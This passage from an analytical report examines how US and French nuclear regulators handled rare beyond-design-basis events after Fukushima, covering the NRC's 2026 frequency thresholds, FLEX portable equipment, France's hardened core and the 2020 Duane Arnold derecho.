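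A safety measure against a very rare event is hard to justify under a cost test. Suppose a core melt would cost $100 billion, and analysts estimate that a hazard would cause one at a given plant once in a million years. Preventing it over the plant's remaining 30 years is worth $3 million, so a $10 million measure fails. If the true frequency is once in 100,000 years, prevention is worth $30 million and the same measure passes. The decision depends on the estimated frequency, which nobody can check against experience because the event is so rare.

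Miller and colleagues called the result of these additions a "patchwork". Some rare events were covered by a regulation with its own quality standard, some by a regulation without one, and others only by a voluntary industry commitment. The voluntary measures included severe accident guidelines and the vents that relieve pressure in the type of containment used at the three Fukushima reactors that melted down. NRC inspectors paid little attention to these measures because there was no requirement to inspect against.

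### Twelve recommendations

The task force worked for less than four months. It judged a sequence like the one at Fukushima unlikely in the United States and found that continued plant operation posed no imminent risk. But it called the NRC's approach "incomplete without a strong program for dealing with the unexpected" and made 12 recommendations.

| No. | What the NRC should do | Timing |
|---|---|---|
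| 1 | Create a coherent framework for adequate protection that balances defence in depth and calculated risk | Near term |
| 2 | Make plants reevaluate earthquake and flood hazards and upgrade their protection where necessary | Near term |
| 3 | Study fires and floods that an earthquake might cause | Longer term |
| 4 | Strengthen the ability to cope with station blackout, including after events beyond the design basis | Near term |
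| 5 | Require reliable vents in boiling water reactors with two older types of containment | Near term |
| 6 | Study hydrogen control in the containment and other buildings | Longer term |
| 7 | Improve the water supply and instruments of used-fuel pools | Near term |
| 8 | Strengthen each plant's separate sets of emergency procedures and join them up | Near term |
| 9 | Make emergency plans cover long blackouts and accidents at several reactors | Near term |
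| 10 | Study further emergency planning for those situations | Longer term |
| 11 | Study decision-making, radiation monitoring and public education | Longer term |
| 12 | Give defence in depth more weight in plant inspections | Near term |

Most of the recommendations deal with particular equipment, plans or hazards. Recommendation 4, for example, was a step towards FLEX, the US strategy of keeping portable pumps, generators and hoses. Recommendation 1 instead concerns how the NRC decides what to require.

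### The "extended design basis"

The task force wanted a separate part of the regulations for "extended design-basis" requirements. This part would contain the existing rules on blackout, failed shutdown, large fires and aircraft impacts, along with subjects that the NRC had left to the industry, such as the severe accident guidelines. Industry groups could still help plants meet requirements uniformly, as they had with the post-2001 guidance for fires and explosions, but voluntary measures would no longer replace requirements.

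The category would have its own quality standards, as design-basis equipment does, and its own process for controlling later changes at a plant. PRA would help decide where an event belonged. More frequent events would stay in the design basis under the strictest standards, and rarer but still important ones would go into this category. An event could also move from the design basis into this category if the strictest standards were excessive for it.

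Miller and colleagues proposed four steps. The commissioners would first issue a policy statement that made extended design-basis requirements an essential part of adequate protection. The staff would then write the new rules. They would also revise the NRC's cost-benefit guidelines so that defence in depth counted alongside calculated risk. Finally, they would review the weaknesses that operators had found voluntarily during the 1990s and decide which ones to address with requirements.

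The framework would not have created or removed any requirement by itself, but it would have changed later decisions. Suppose researchers found in 2015 that a solar storm could bring down the grid for months. Under the existing system, the NRC would have to write a separate rule, set a new quality standard for the equipment and probably pass the cost test. Under the framework, the standard would already exist, and the staff would mainly have to decide whether the event was important enough for the extended category.

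This makes Recommendation 1 a general revision, although it would help more with known hazards than with unknown ones. Only revisiting the old searches would look for weaknesses, and those searches were at least ten years old. A reasonable objection to the policy statement is that if rare events become part of adequate protection, cost no longer limits what the NRC can demand, and there is always a rarer event to consider. The task force wrote that requirements for existing plants should stay "within reasonable and practical bounds", but it did not define those bounds.

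### Was the "nexus" test a good one?

The task force considered only subjects with a "nexus" to Fukushima, meaning a connection with the event that started the accident, the response of equipment and staff, or the way the accident developed. It set this limit because some broader measures adopted after Three Mile Island had a poor record.

Miller and colleagues name no examples, so it is hard to tell how many of the 120 or so actions they had in mind. At least one well-known removal does not fit their claim, because the measure was directly connected with the accident and still turned out to be of little use. Staff at Three Mile Island had struggled to take samples of highly radioactive coolant, and the NRC then required plants to install equipment for this. Around 2000 it allowed plants to remove the equipment because operators could get the information they needed by other means.

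When the NRC imposed the measures for large fires and explosions, they had no connection with any reactor accident, but the task force counted them as extra protection in an accident like Fukushima. So a link to the last accident seems to be a poor guide to whether a measure is worthwhile, and no substitute for a structured review.

The task force had better reasons for a narrow scope. It had little time, and much of the information from Japan was unreliable. Recommendations with an obvious link to the accident were also easier to defend. These are good reasons to limit the first review, but not to leave other subjects out of the later ones.

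In practice, the test restricted some subjects much more than others. A long blackout can have many causes, so the recommendations on power, cooling and emergency plans would help in accidents very different from Fukushima. The work on hazards was narrower, because the task force considered earthquakes, floods, high winds and external fires but pursued only earthquakes and floods. It explained this partly by advances in knowledge about those two hazards since the plants were built. That is a sound reason to start with them, but it does not show that the old assumptions about wind and fire were adequate.

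### Why the commissioners refused Recommendation 1

In August 2011 the commissioners separated Recommendation 1 from the other 11 and gave the staff 18 months to develop options. The more specific recommendations went ahead under the existing system. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a US group that has long criticised the NRC, objected to this order because the new framework was supposed to guide the other changes.

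In December 2013 the staff made a smaller proposal, which included a "design-basis extension" category for rare events, a clearer policy on defence in depth, and clarification of the role of voluntary industry measures. Industry representatives argued that the existing rules worked and that a new category was unnecessary. In May 2014 the commissioners rejected the category and the defence-in-depth policy as responses to Fukushima and told the staff to reconsider both in a separate project on risk management.

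That project had grown out of a 2012 report in which a group under Commissioner George Apostolakis proposed a category for events outside the design basis. The project did not lead to such a category either. In 2016 the commissioners decided to keep the existing framework for power reactors.

The order of work probably made the refusal more likely, because by 2014 the NRC had already ordered the most urgent equipment and hazard studies. Opponents could say that it had managed well enough without a new framework. The remaining benefit would come from better decisions about future hazards, and that benefit is real but very hard to quantify. A 2019 rule brought the post-Fukushima equipment and the post-2001 plans for fires and explosions into one regulation, but it left the wider patchwork of requirements in place.

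### An end date for the aircraft rule

In April 2025 President Trump ordered several agencies, including the NRC, to attach expiry dates to many of their energy regulations. The NRC concluded that the vast majority of its rules fell outside the order, but it chose to include the aircraft rule, which it considered outdated. It withdrew a first attempt in January 2026 after critical comments and tried again in April. Under the NRC's *The Sunset Rule* (2026), the aircraft rule lapses on 8 April 2027 unless the agency extends it. Before deciding, the agency must ask the public about the rule's costs and benefits.

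The NRC gave several reasons. It had never considered the rule necessary for adequate protection. Airport security is now tighter and cockpits are harder to enter, which makes an attack less likely. Applicants must still assess aircraft hazards when they choose a site. The 2019 rule on beyond-design-basis events also requires plans for large fires and explosions, including those that follow an aircraft crash.

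Six of the 15 public submissions raised objections that the NRC considered significant. They came from three private citizens, agencies of the states of Nevada and New York, and the Institute for Policy Integrity, an academic organisation. Several commenters argued that the 2019 rule deals with the response to a crash, whereas the aircraft rule affects the plant's design. The NRC conceded that the two rules have "slightly different objectives" but did not change its decision.

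The commenters' point is strong. A plan for a burning plant depends on staff who have survived and can reach their equipment, while a thick wall or a second set of pumps on the far side of the building works without anyone's help.

The NRC's argument about cost is also weaker than it looks. The agency expects some small and advanced reactors to lack the robust containment of a large reactor, so designing them to withstand an airliner would cost much more than it assumed in 2009. But without that containment, they would also start with less protection. The NRC replies that passive safety features and a smaller site make up for at least part of the difference. That may well be true of many designs, but a designer would need the aircraft assessment to check whether it is true of a particular one.

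The NRC partly agreed with the commenters on two points. It agreed to do a full cost-benefit analysis before removing the rule. It also agreed that, once the rule is gone, some plants could change features they had included because of it, subject to the ordinary safety review of plant changes.

The task force had included the aircraft rule in the extended design-basis category it proposed under Recommendation 1. If the commissioners had made that category part of adequate protection, the NRC would have found it harder to treat the rule as an optional improvement.

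### The definitions proposed in July 2026

On 1 July 2026 the NRC proposed what it called the most comprehensive modernisation of reactor licensing in decades (NRC, 2026). The 17-part proposal carries out another presidential order, issued in May 2025, that required the agency to rewrite its regulations and focus safety assessments on "credible, realistic risks". One part would add legal definitions of "design basis event" and "beyond design basis event".

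The existing rules use the term "design basis event" to decide which equipment counts as safety-related, but their general definitions do not explain it. In practice, NRC staff have taken the list of events from a review manual for large water-cooled reactors. In its proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, the NRC explains that this list fits newer designs poorly and could lead to analyses of unrealistic events.

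The new definitions would sort events by how often the initiating event is likely to occur. The numerical thresholds are in draft guidance, and applicants may propose others if they can justify them. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), an expert body that by law advises the NRC, sets out the thresholds in *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026).

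| Category | Initiating events per reactor per year | What the applicant must do |
|---|---|---|
| Design basis event | At least 1 in 10,000 | Show with conservative methods that safety-related equipment can handle it |
| Beyond design basis event | From 1 in 1 million up to 1 in 10,000 | Analyse it with realistic assumptions, count any equipment that the event leaves working, and check for cliff-edge effects |
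| Non-credible event | Below 1 in 1 million | Nothing, unless another rule requires it |

The comparison uses the upper 95% confidence bound on the frequency, so a poorly known event tends to fall into a stricter category than its best estimate would put it in. Applicants must still address station blackout and failure to shut down, whatever their calculated frequency, although they can ask for an exemption. The definitions would bind anyone who applies for a new reactor more than 180 days after the rule takes effect, and would be optional for existing plants.

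The thresholds can add events as well as remove them. At an ACRS meeting in July, the NRC's Kevin Coyne described a comparison with records from operating plants (transcript in NRC, *737th Meeting Advisory Committee On Reactor Safeguards (ACRS)*, 2026). Most of the usual design-basis events would stay where they are. The violent ejection of a control rod would probably drop to a lower category because it is rare. The loss of a safety-related electrical supply inside the plant would be added because it happens about once in 1,000 reactor-years.

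The 2026 definitions are close to Recommendation 1 in structure, with strict treatment for frequent events and lighter but defined treatment for rarer ones. Their purpose is different, though. The task force wanted firmer requirements for rare events at existing plants, and it named no frequency below which an event could be ignored. The 2026 definitions are compulsory only for new applications and include such a cutoff. The NRC acknowledges that the cutoff could remove some events from the analysis if no regulation specifically covers them.

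### How much data a one-in-a-million threshold needs

The NRC describes its thresholds as "data-backed", but operating experience alone cannot show that an event is this rare. If an event has never happened in $N$ reactor-years, the upper 95% bound on its yearly frequency is about

$$f_{95} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. An event that has never happened in that time could still have a frequency of about 1 in 7,000 per reactor-year, which is above the threshold for a design basis event. Showing from experience alone that an event is rarer than 1 in 1 million per reactor-year would take three million reactor-years without one. Applicants have to supplement operating experience with models, component tests, geological records or data from other industries. Designers of new types of reactor have hardly any operating experience to use.

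A confidence bound covers only the uncertainties that the analyst includes in the model. The rough estimate given earlier for a flooded platform at Fukushima Daiichi, about once in 5,000 years, would make that flood a design basis event under the 2026 thresholds. But an analyst who relied on TEPCO's standard method could have classed the same flood as non-credible, because the method left out the earthquake in question. The NRC has separate guidance for several natural hazards, but an analyst could also leave out equipment failures in an unfamiliar design.

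The thresholds also apply to one event at a time. If a design has 50 different initiating events, each just below 1 in 1 million per year, one of them will occur about once in 20,000 years. An applicant might then not have to analyse any of them, even though their combined frequency is far from negligible. The draft guidance covers how to group similar events before comparing them with the thresholds, and its effect will depend largely on how strictly the NRC applies it.

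The staff could have reduced this problem by setting thresholds for whole accident sequences, including later equipment failures, or for their consequences. They decided against it because applicants would need a detailed PRA. That decision keeps the method simple, but an event that occurs once in two million years and always melts the core gets less attention than a harmless one that occurs every ten years.

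### Comments and timetable

The ACRS called the approach "viable" and supported the wider package, but suggested adding limits on consequences within each category. It also disagreed with a statement in the draft guidance that complying with the existing licensing rules automatically gives a plant adequate defence in depth. The committee wrote that the requirements for blackout and failed shutdown came from experience with water-cooled reactors and may not be enough for a design with a different coolant and different safety systems. A draft of the letter, read aloud by the committee's vice chair at the July meeting, was blunter and attributed those requirements to "operational surprises". This point seems the most important of the committee's comments, because new designs have not yet had time to reveal similar problems.

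At the same meeting, Jon Facemire of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the US industry's trade association, called the thresholds reasonable and in line with precedent. He pointed out that another method for licensing advanced reactors goes down to 1 in 2 million, and asked whether applicants who use it could switch to the new cutoff. That method's limit applies to complete accident sequences, while the new cutoff applies to the events that start them, so the two numbers are not directly comparable. A sequence can never be more frequent than its starting event, so an applicant who applied the new, higher cutoff to sequences would drop even more accidents from the analysis.

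Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists criticised the whole package, arguing that it relies on PRA beyond what the technique can support. He also argued that it replaces common standards with staff discretion, which he said was "going in the direction of chaos". His concern about discretion applies to the definitions too, because their fixed thresholds are in guidance and applicants may propose their own.

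NRC chairman Ho Nieh defended the package as a way to remove "rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism", according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026). The agency estimates that the 17 parts together would save it and the industry $1.86 billion, or about $800 million if future savings are discounted at 7% a year.

The public had 46 days to comment, until 31 August. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance asked for another 30 days because of the proposal's length. NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a set of slides for a public meeting on 5 August, still listed 31 August as the deadline and December 2026 as the estimated publication date for the final rule. The ACRS had warned that such a broad package, written so quickly, could contain gaps and contradictions, and it asked the staff to look for them during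 the comment period.

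## Portable and hardened equipment for any loss of power or cooling

The NRC's commissioners never adopted the proposed category for rare events, but they acted quickly on equipment. On 12 March 2012, a year after the tsunami, the agency ordered every US plant to prepare to cool its fuel indefinitely without its installed AC power sources. The NRC considered this necessary for adequate protection, so it did not have to justify the cost. The industry responded with FLEX, which relies on portable equipment. In June 2012 ASN ordered EDF to propose a hardened core of equipment for each French reactor, with more of it fixed in place inside strong buildings than under FLEX.

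Under both FLEX and the hardened core, engineers assume that a plant has already lost power and cooling, and work out how to restore them. To add a hazard to a design basis, by contrast, they have to estimate how severe it could be, trace how it would reach the plant and protect whatever it would damage. Sena (2014), who ran the nuclear plants of the US utility FirstEnergy, told the NRC that plants needed solutions "regardless of initiating event".

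Engineers still have to decide what else will be working when the power fails, who will be there to help, and where the spare equipment is stored. To make those decisions, they have to consider particular hazards again.

### What US plants assume is left

The NRC explained in its guidance that the order applies to a loss of power and cooling at all of a site's reactors at once. Most of the details are in the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Diverse and Flexible Coping Strategies (FLEX) Implementation Guide* (2016), first issued in August 2012. The idea was older than Fukushima and, according to Nuclear Engineering International, grew out of the portable equipment that plants had bought after 2001 for large fires and explosions.

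NEI tells operators to use no specific initiating event. They start from the following state.

| Assumed lost | Assumed still available |
|---|---|
| Grid power, with no prospect of an early return | Station batteries and the circuits they feed |
| All emergency diesels and other installed backup generators | Switchboards, cables and battery chargers that the plant's design protects |
| The pumps that draw water from the river or sea | The water itself, and strong pipes leading to it |
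| Tanks and equipment too weak for the site's design-basis hazards | Tanks and equipment strong enough for them |

Some of the other assumptions make the task harder. All the reactors have run at full power for at least 100 days, so they give off a lot of decay heat, and only the minimum shift is on duty. Others make the task easier. The control rods go in, the valves work, no large pipe breaks, nobody is attacking the plant, and every member of the shift is available to help.

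The assumption about batteries is surprising in a response to Fukushima, where Units 1 and 2 also lost battery power. A plant that prepared only for NEI's starting state would not have been ready for the same event. NEI's guidance on earthquakes fills part of this gap. Each plant must have instructions for reading essential instruments with a handheld meter and for running critical equipment without its control power, both of which could have helped the operators of Unit 1.

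### Three phases and one spare

The response has three phases. Staff first rely on installed equipment, mainly batteries and steam-driven pumps. They then bring out portable generators and pumps stored at or near the site. Finally, they receive more equipment from outside. The industry set up two national centres for this, in Phoenix and Memphis, which can send equipment to any US plant, according to the NRC's *Environmental Assessment Supporting the Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events Final Rule* (2019).

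A site needs enough portable equipment for all its reactors plus one spare, so a site with two reactors normally has three pumps and three sets of generators. Hoses and cables need only 10% spare length. Each pump or generator needs two places to connect to the plant. The main connection must be permanently installed, but staff may have to take a valve apart to use the second one. For each hazard, at least one of the two connections must be likely to survive.

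A spare pump is very effective against ordinary breakdowns. If each pump has a 5% chance of failing when needed and a site with two reactors needs two pumps, having only two leaves a 9.8% chance that at least one reactor has no working pump. A third pump reduces that chance to 0.7%. But if there is also a 2% chance that the event has destroyed the storage building and everything in it, the total rises to 2.7%, and keeping more spares in the same building would hardly reduce it.

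NEI asks operators to store the equipment so that no single external event can reasonably disable a full set. For earthquakes, the building may meet either the plant's own design-basis level or a standard code for ordinary buildings. For floods, the equipment may be stored above the design-basis flood level, in a building that keeps the water out, or below that level if staff would have time to move it. For tornadoes, an operator may use two separate storage locations. US tornadoes usually travel from the west or south-west, so NEI recommends placing the two locations on a north–south line to make it less likely that one tornado hits both.

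These precautions are sensible, but the levels come largely from the design basis, and FLEX is meant for events that exceed it. Until its 2019 rule, the NRC had not settled whether the equipment must also survive hazards recalculated after 2011.

### One blackout, hour by hour

Most US plants must by law be able to last four hours on batteries, Nuclear Engineering International reports. Operators can stretch this by switching off everything they can do without. Suppose they cut the load to a third after $t_s$ hours. If the batteries hold a fixed amount of charge, they last

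$$t_{\text{total}} = t_s + 3\,(4 - t_s) = 12 - 2t_s$$

hours in total. Cutting the load after one hour gives ten hours of battery power, and each further hour of delay costs two.

The timeline below is for an imaginary pressurised water reactor. The times up to 12 hours are invented, while those at 24 and 72 hours come from NEI's guide.

| Hours after the blackout | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The grid and all installed generators fail. The control rods go in, and a steam-driven pump feeds water to the steam generators |
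| 1 | Operators give up on restarting the diesels soon, declare an extended blackout and cut the battery load |
| 1–7 | A crew clears debris, tows a generator from the store and lays cables |
| 7 | The generator starts to recharge the batteries, three hours before they would have run out |
| 12 | The tank that supplies the steam generators runs low, and a portable pump starts drawing from the river |
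| 24 | Up to this point, the plant has had to manage with what is on site |
| 72 | Outside suppliers can now provide a continuous flow of fuel and other supplies |

The result depends heavily on the decision at one hour. If the operators spend another two hours on the diesels, the batteries last only six hours and the crew finishes after nine. The crew then finishes three hours after the batteries run out, rather than three hours before.

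Switching off battery loads can also make it impossible to restart the ordinary diesels, so operators must decide whether to give up one way of restoring power to gain time for another.

The whole timeline also depends on the steam-driven pump. The European stress tests found that if this pump fails at the start, the fuel in a large pressurised water reactor may overheat within one to four hours. A portable pump can then protect the core only if a crew connects it unusually fast. NEI allows operators to keep equipment in its working position when time is this short.

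### What the French hardened core must do

The French response includes mobile equipment that crews can deploy quickly and permanent equipment in solid buildings, according to *Les mesures de renforcement du parc nucléaire français 10 ans après Fukushima* (2021), a report from the French energy think tank Institut négaWatt. In 2012, European reviewers praised the plan for a hardened core (ASN, *Approval of the report on the results of stress tests*, 2012).

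The hardened core is meant to prevent fuel from melting or limit how far it melts, limit massive radioactive releases, and let EDF manage the emergency. EDF has to design it for a long loss of power or cooling and for natural hazards more severe than those in the design basis. ASN defined these situations in January 2014. The earthquake must be at least 50% stronger than the site's existing design earthquake, and at least as strong as one with a return period of 20,000 years. The flood level varies from site to site. The hazards also include very heavy rain, wind, lightning, hail and tornadoes.

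These levels are well above those for US stores, but they could still be exceeded. If the hardened core at each of the 19 French sites could withstand earthquakes only up to the 20,000-year level, and earthquakes at different sites were independent, there would be about a 4% chance of a stronger earthquake striking at least one site in 40 years.

ASNR's *Les centrales nucléaires d'EDF* (2026) lists the main parts of each reactor's hardened core. A last-resort diesel generator supplies electricity, and a last-resort water source supplies the steam generators and the fuel pool. Other equipment injects borated water into the reactor at high pressure. The boron absorbs neutrons, which keeps the chain reaction stopped. There is also equipment to cool the containment and the fuel pool, and to stabilise molten fuel on the concrete floor if it breaks through the reactor vessel. The hardened core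 has its own controls, instruments and electrical circuits.

A rapid-response force, known by its French initials FARN, supports the sites from outside. Its crews can reach a damaged plant within 24 hours, relieve the operators, and connect pumps, generators and air compressors to fittings that EDF has installed on every reactor.

### How much France has installed

The dates below come from ASNR's *Actions engagées après l'accident de la centrale nucléaire de Fukushima* (2026), a status note from February 2026.

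| Measure | Position in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Rapid-response force | Able since the end of 2015 to help all the reactors at any one site |
| Barriers to keep extreme floods out of nuclear buildings | In place since 2017 wherever sites needed them |
| Last-resort diesels | One at every reactor since February 2021 |
| Last-resort wells, ponds or tanks | EDF is still installing the last ones, and the reactors concerned have temporary sources |
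| Protected emergency centres | First one opened in October 2020, at Flamanville; the others due in 2026 or 2027 |
| Complete hardened core | EDF is installing it during the ten-yearly reviews |

The newest French reactor, at Flamanville, needed few additions because its original design earthquake was stronger than the extreme one. Its extra water comes from a pond at the top of a cliff.

In an opinion on the 1,300-megawatt reactors, ASNR (2026) noted that the safety case for the reactors as they stood after their third ten-yearly review takes no credit for the last-resort diesel, even though it is installed. This is probably because much of the equipment the diesel should supply arrives only with the fourth review. The diesel is already useful in a blackout, but it does not yet provide everything that ASN ordered after Fukushima.

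Some of the design was also still unsettled more than a decade after the order. In *ASN's Dispositions du Noyau Dur Post-Fukushima (2024)*, the regulator asked EDF by letter to add several items to the hardened equipment, including valves, level gauges and a system for pumping leaked radioactive water back into the reactor building. That system would have to keep working for a year after a core melt. ASN also questioned how operators could tell how much water was left in the reactor. EDF had proposed that emergency teams infer it from temperatures, pressures and pump flow.

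These may look like small points, but the operators at Fukushima could not read the water level either.

### Comparing the two programmes

FLEX was in place before France's last-resort diesels. The industry committed every US operator to order or contract for emergency equipment by 31 March 2012, according to Power Magazine's *NEI*. The NRC's order set a final deadline of the end of 2016 for most plants, and by July 2019 the agency had reported that the stores and both national centres were finished. France had its rapid-response force ready at about the same time, but the diesels took until 2021. Much of the difference therefore comes from the choice between mobile and fixed equipment. A plant can buy a generator on a trailer in months, but a bunkered one needs foundations, a building and permanent cables.

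Costs are hard to compare because the published figures cover different work. NRC (2019) puts the cost at about $110,000 per site, or $7.2 million in total, but this covers only the changes that came with its later rule, after plants had bought the equipment. Industry estimates for all US work after Fukushima are around $4 billion, or about $40 million per reactor. EDF first estimated its own work at about €10 billion, or €170 million for each of its 58 reactors, and had already planned roughly half of that spending. The US industry and EDF totals both include more than the equipment described here, but on these figures the French approach appears to have cost several times as much per reactor.

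That spending makes France less dependent on people in the first hours. Workers don't have to tow a bunkered diesel through debris or lay its cables in the dark. EDF has also agreed to let operators control some of the valves from the control room instead of sending someone to them.

This advantage shrinks with time. The steam generators can shed heat only while their relief valves work, and after 36 hours those valves need compressed air from a mobile compressor that the rapid-response force brings. The force also brings parts of the cooling systems for the containment and the fuel pool. ASN's 2024 letter included a group of requests about whether staff could reach the equipment in extreme conditions.

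The programmes also differ in how their equipment might fail together. A last-resort diesel of the same model as the emergency diesels could share their faults. ASNR (2026) confirms that the last-resort diesels at the Cattenom plant differ in design from the two emergency diesels at each reactor. But each reactor has only one last-resort diesel, while a US site has a spare portable set. Cattenom has another generator for the whole site, which can supply one reactor at a time.

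French reactors are also very similar, and ASNR warns that a design, manufacturing or maintenance fault can therefore affect the whole fleet. US plants vary more, but nearly all follow the same NEI guide. A wrong assumption in that guide could leave many plants with the same weakness, even if they have different pumps.

Outside help can also run short. The French force's stated capacity is one site at a time, which covers all six reactors at Gravelines, the largest site, but may be too little if a storm hits several coastal plants. NEI requires operators to ensure that no single external event can stop outside supplies from reaching a plant, which is easier with two centres in different parts of a large country.

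### Failure rates and the value of practice

Portable equipment breaks down more often than installed equipment. US operators of pressurised water reactors collected early data on it, and Idaho National Laboratory reviewed their estimates during an NRC audit. Hunter (2021) gives the results in *Loss of Offsite Power caused by High Winds during Derecho*, an NRC risk analysis.

| Equipment | Failure to start, compared with installed equipment | Failure while running, compared with installed equipment |
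|---|---|---|
| Portable diesel generators | 3 to 10 times as likely | 2 to 5 times as likely |
| Portable engine-driven pumps | At least 8 times as likely | At least 6 times as likely |

The data were preliminary, and a generator that fails more often is still far better than none. The higher failure rate matters mainly when an operator wants credit for portable equipment in a risk assessment, for example to justify a longer repair of an installed diesel. The NRC's standard plant models applied the failure rates of installed equipment to FLEX equipment, and Hunter considered those rates too optimistic.

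NEI's maintenance rules for portable equipment are looser than those for safety systems. A site may go without its spare for 90 days. If it no longer has a full set for all its reactors, it must start to fix the problem within 72 hours and have a substitute within seven days. This seems reasonable for equipment that a plant will probably never need, but a site that often used these allowances would be less protected than its inventory suggests.

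Training is a larger concern. NEI calls for periodic training and drills, but it also warns against giving operator training for these events "undue weight" compared with other subjects. Plant operators do not have to extend their control room simulators to cover FLEX, so crews can practise the first part of a blackout on a simulator but have to rehearse much of what follows in some other way.

French crews train on simulators, in the emergency rooms and outdoors. EDF (2025) reported that its Tricastin plant held ten emergency exercises and two mobilisation exercises in 2023, on subjects from nuclear accidents to extreme weather and intruders. The number of exercises is weak evidence of how well they went. Crews' times in unannounced exercises, held at night with debris on the route, would be better evidence.

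### The 2020 storm at Duane Arnold

On 10 August 2020, a derecho brought the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa closer to needing FLEX than its staff had planned for. A derecho is a widespread, long-lived windstorm with straight-line winds (NRC, 2021). Gusts exceeded 100 miles per hour at the plant and reached about 130 nearby.

The storm disturbed the grid at 12.35 p.m., and both emergency diesels started automatically. Fourteen minutes later the plant lost all six grid connections. The reactor shut down, the diesels took over, and two steam-driven pumps restored the water level. The wind had driven debris into the river intake. About ten hours after the plant lost grid power, the debris clogged a strainer in the water supply that cooled one of the diesels. Operators opened a bypass, and the diesel kept running. The second diesel's strainer was clogging too, though less badly. Grid power returned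 to the safety equipment after about 25 hours.

Both diesels needed cooling water from electric pumps, the pumps needed electricity from the diesels, and both water supplies came from the same debris-filled river. If the second strainer had also clogged and the bypass had failed, the plant could have lost power and cooling water together.

NEI's guide covers hurricanes and tornadoes but excludes extreme straight-line winds of this kind, because NEI did not expect them to contribute significantly to a simultaneous loss of power and heat sink. Duane Arnold did not lose both, but it came close enough to show that the exclusion was wrong, or at least too confident. The mistake did little harm because the portable equipment would have worked the same way after any storm, which is probably the best practical evidence for starting from a lost function.

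The Duane Arnold derecho is also evidence that it still matters which hazards the storage buildings for portable equipment are designed to withstand. *Duane Arnold Derecho* (Leech, 2022) reports that the wind damaged one FLEX building, although the equipment inside remained functional. Most US plants east of the Rocky Mountains have to protect their portable equipment against tornadoes. Plants further west generally do not, so their storage buildings could be more vulnerable to a straight-line windstorm.

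Nobody used the equipment. After the storm passed, the staff discussed moving it into position but decided to leave it where it was. The event therefore tested whether the equipment would survive, but not whether a crew could connect it in time.

### How much difference FLEX made on paper

Hunter calculated a 1 in 1,250 chance that the storm would have led to core damage, given what had failed and the usual failure rates for everything else. That is more than 400 times the level at which the NRC classes an event at this plant as an accident precursor. The plant had only two emergency diesels and no neighbouring reactor to draw power from. The table shows how changing one assumption at a time affects the result.

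| Assumption | Chance of core damage |
|---|---|
| Best estimate, with portable equipment failing three times as often as installed | 1 in 1,250 |
| Portable equipment fails ten times as often | 1 in 830 |
| FLEX does not help if only the larger steam-driven pump works | 1 in 590 |
| Staff make errors with FLEX five times as often | 1 in 530 |
| No FLEX at all | 1 in 130 |

FLEX cut the calculated risk by a factor of about ten, and by at least four under each of the pessimistic assumptions. This result depends more on the crew than on the equipment. Nobody had yet analyzed the crew's tasks in detail, so the crew error rates were placeholders that the model's developers had judged reasonable. The factor of ten is therefore partly an educated guess about how well tired people would do an unfamiliar job.

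In the same calculation, about 35% of the remaining risk came from a sequence that portable equipment cannot prevent. Both diesels and both steam-driven pumps fail and no power returns within 30 minutes, which is too little time to bring the equipment out of storage.

At least one NRC staff member formally disagreed with the agency's first evaluation of the storm, according to the NRC's *Public Meeting on Risk Insights Associated with DAEC Derecho*. The later analysis found a high risk even though the emergency systems had worked and inspectors had found no violation. The NRC then studied eight other plants and concluded that none faced enough risk from a similar storm to justify immediate action. It recommended no new requirements but identified features that would help, such as a second source of cooling water for the diesels or a generator that needs no cooling water.

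Duane Arnold's owner had already planned to close the plant on 30 October 2020. World Nuclear News' *Iowa reactor to remain offline until closure date* reports that the storm had wrecked the plant's cooling towers and that the owner judged it could not repair them before that date.

### Where the assumptions run out

FLEX works only if the reactor has shut down, because a pump sized for decay heat could not cool a running reactor. Automatic shutdown is very reliable, but it failed at Salem in 1983, and an unfamiliar event might cause both a blackout and a failed shutdown.

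The cooling circuit must also be nearly intact. NEI assumes normal leaks and leaking pump seals at the start, but no broken pipe. EDF has prepared a separate hardened-core procedure for a reactor with a hole about an inch across in the circuit. In 2024 ASN noted that EDF had not yet said which reading would prompt operators to switch to that procedure.

People have to be able to reach the equipment. NEI assumes that everyone on the shift is fit to work and that roads are nearly back to normal within 24 hours. A FLEX plan could still work if roads were blocked for a few hours, as at Blayais. A chemical spill, an armed attack or radiation from a neighbouring reactor that has already melted could keep crews indoors for longer. The French emergency centres would shelter the staff in such conditions, but someone would still have to go outside to connect a hose.

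Refuelling is another weak point. NEI did not design FLEX explicitly for reactors in an outage, because reactors spend less than 10% of their time in one. NEI asks operators to provide connection points and suitable pumps, and to consider positioning equipment beforehand, but does not require a full timeline. The stress tests found that a reactor open for refuelling may have as little as one to three hours before its fuel overheats. One of the four reactors at Blayais was just finishing an outage on the night of the flood.

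## Recalculated floods and earthquakes and the 2019 US rule

On 12 March 2012, the NRC ordered US plants to prepare for a long loss of power and asked their operators to recalculate the floods and earthquakes that could strike each site. Many of the existing figures were decades old. NRC staff later drafted a rule that would have joined the two projects by requiring operators to protect their portable equipment against the recalculated hazards. In January 2019, the commissioners voted three to two to leave that requirement out.

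In the first phase of the information request, operators recalculated the hazard using current data and the methods the NRC applies to new plants. Where the result exceeded the design basis, they also studied how the larger hazard would affect the plant. In the second phase, NRC staff decided whether to order changes. The new figures did not by themselves change any plant's design basis.

An operator that found a higher flood level also had to report what it would do until the review ended. TEPCO had taken no such step after its 2008 trial calculation.

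### New data and methods

The NRC's list of flood causes now covers rivers, upstream dam failures, intense rain on the site itself, storm surges, tsunamis, seiches, ice jams, shifting river channels and groundwater, according to its *Process for the Ongoing Assessment of Natural Hazard Information (POANHI)*. The French list drawn up after Blayais is similar but also includes burst pipes and swell from the plant's own pumps. GZA, an engineering firm that did several of the US studies, used rainfall estimates specific to each site and two-dimensional models that combine hurricane surge, river flow and waves. These models show where water flows between buildings and how high it rises.

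Rain on the site deserves the most explanation, because most plants had to deal with it. A simplified calculation treats the edge of the site as a weir. If the drains are blocked, the water rises until it flows off as fast as it falls, at a depth of roughly

$$h = \left(\frac{i\,A}{1.7\,W}\right)^{2/3}$$

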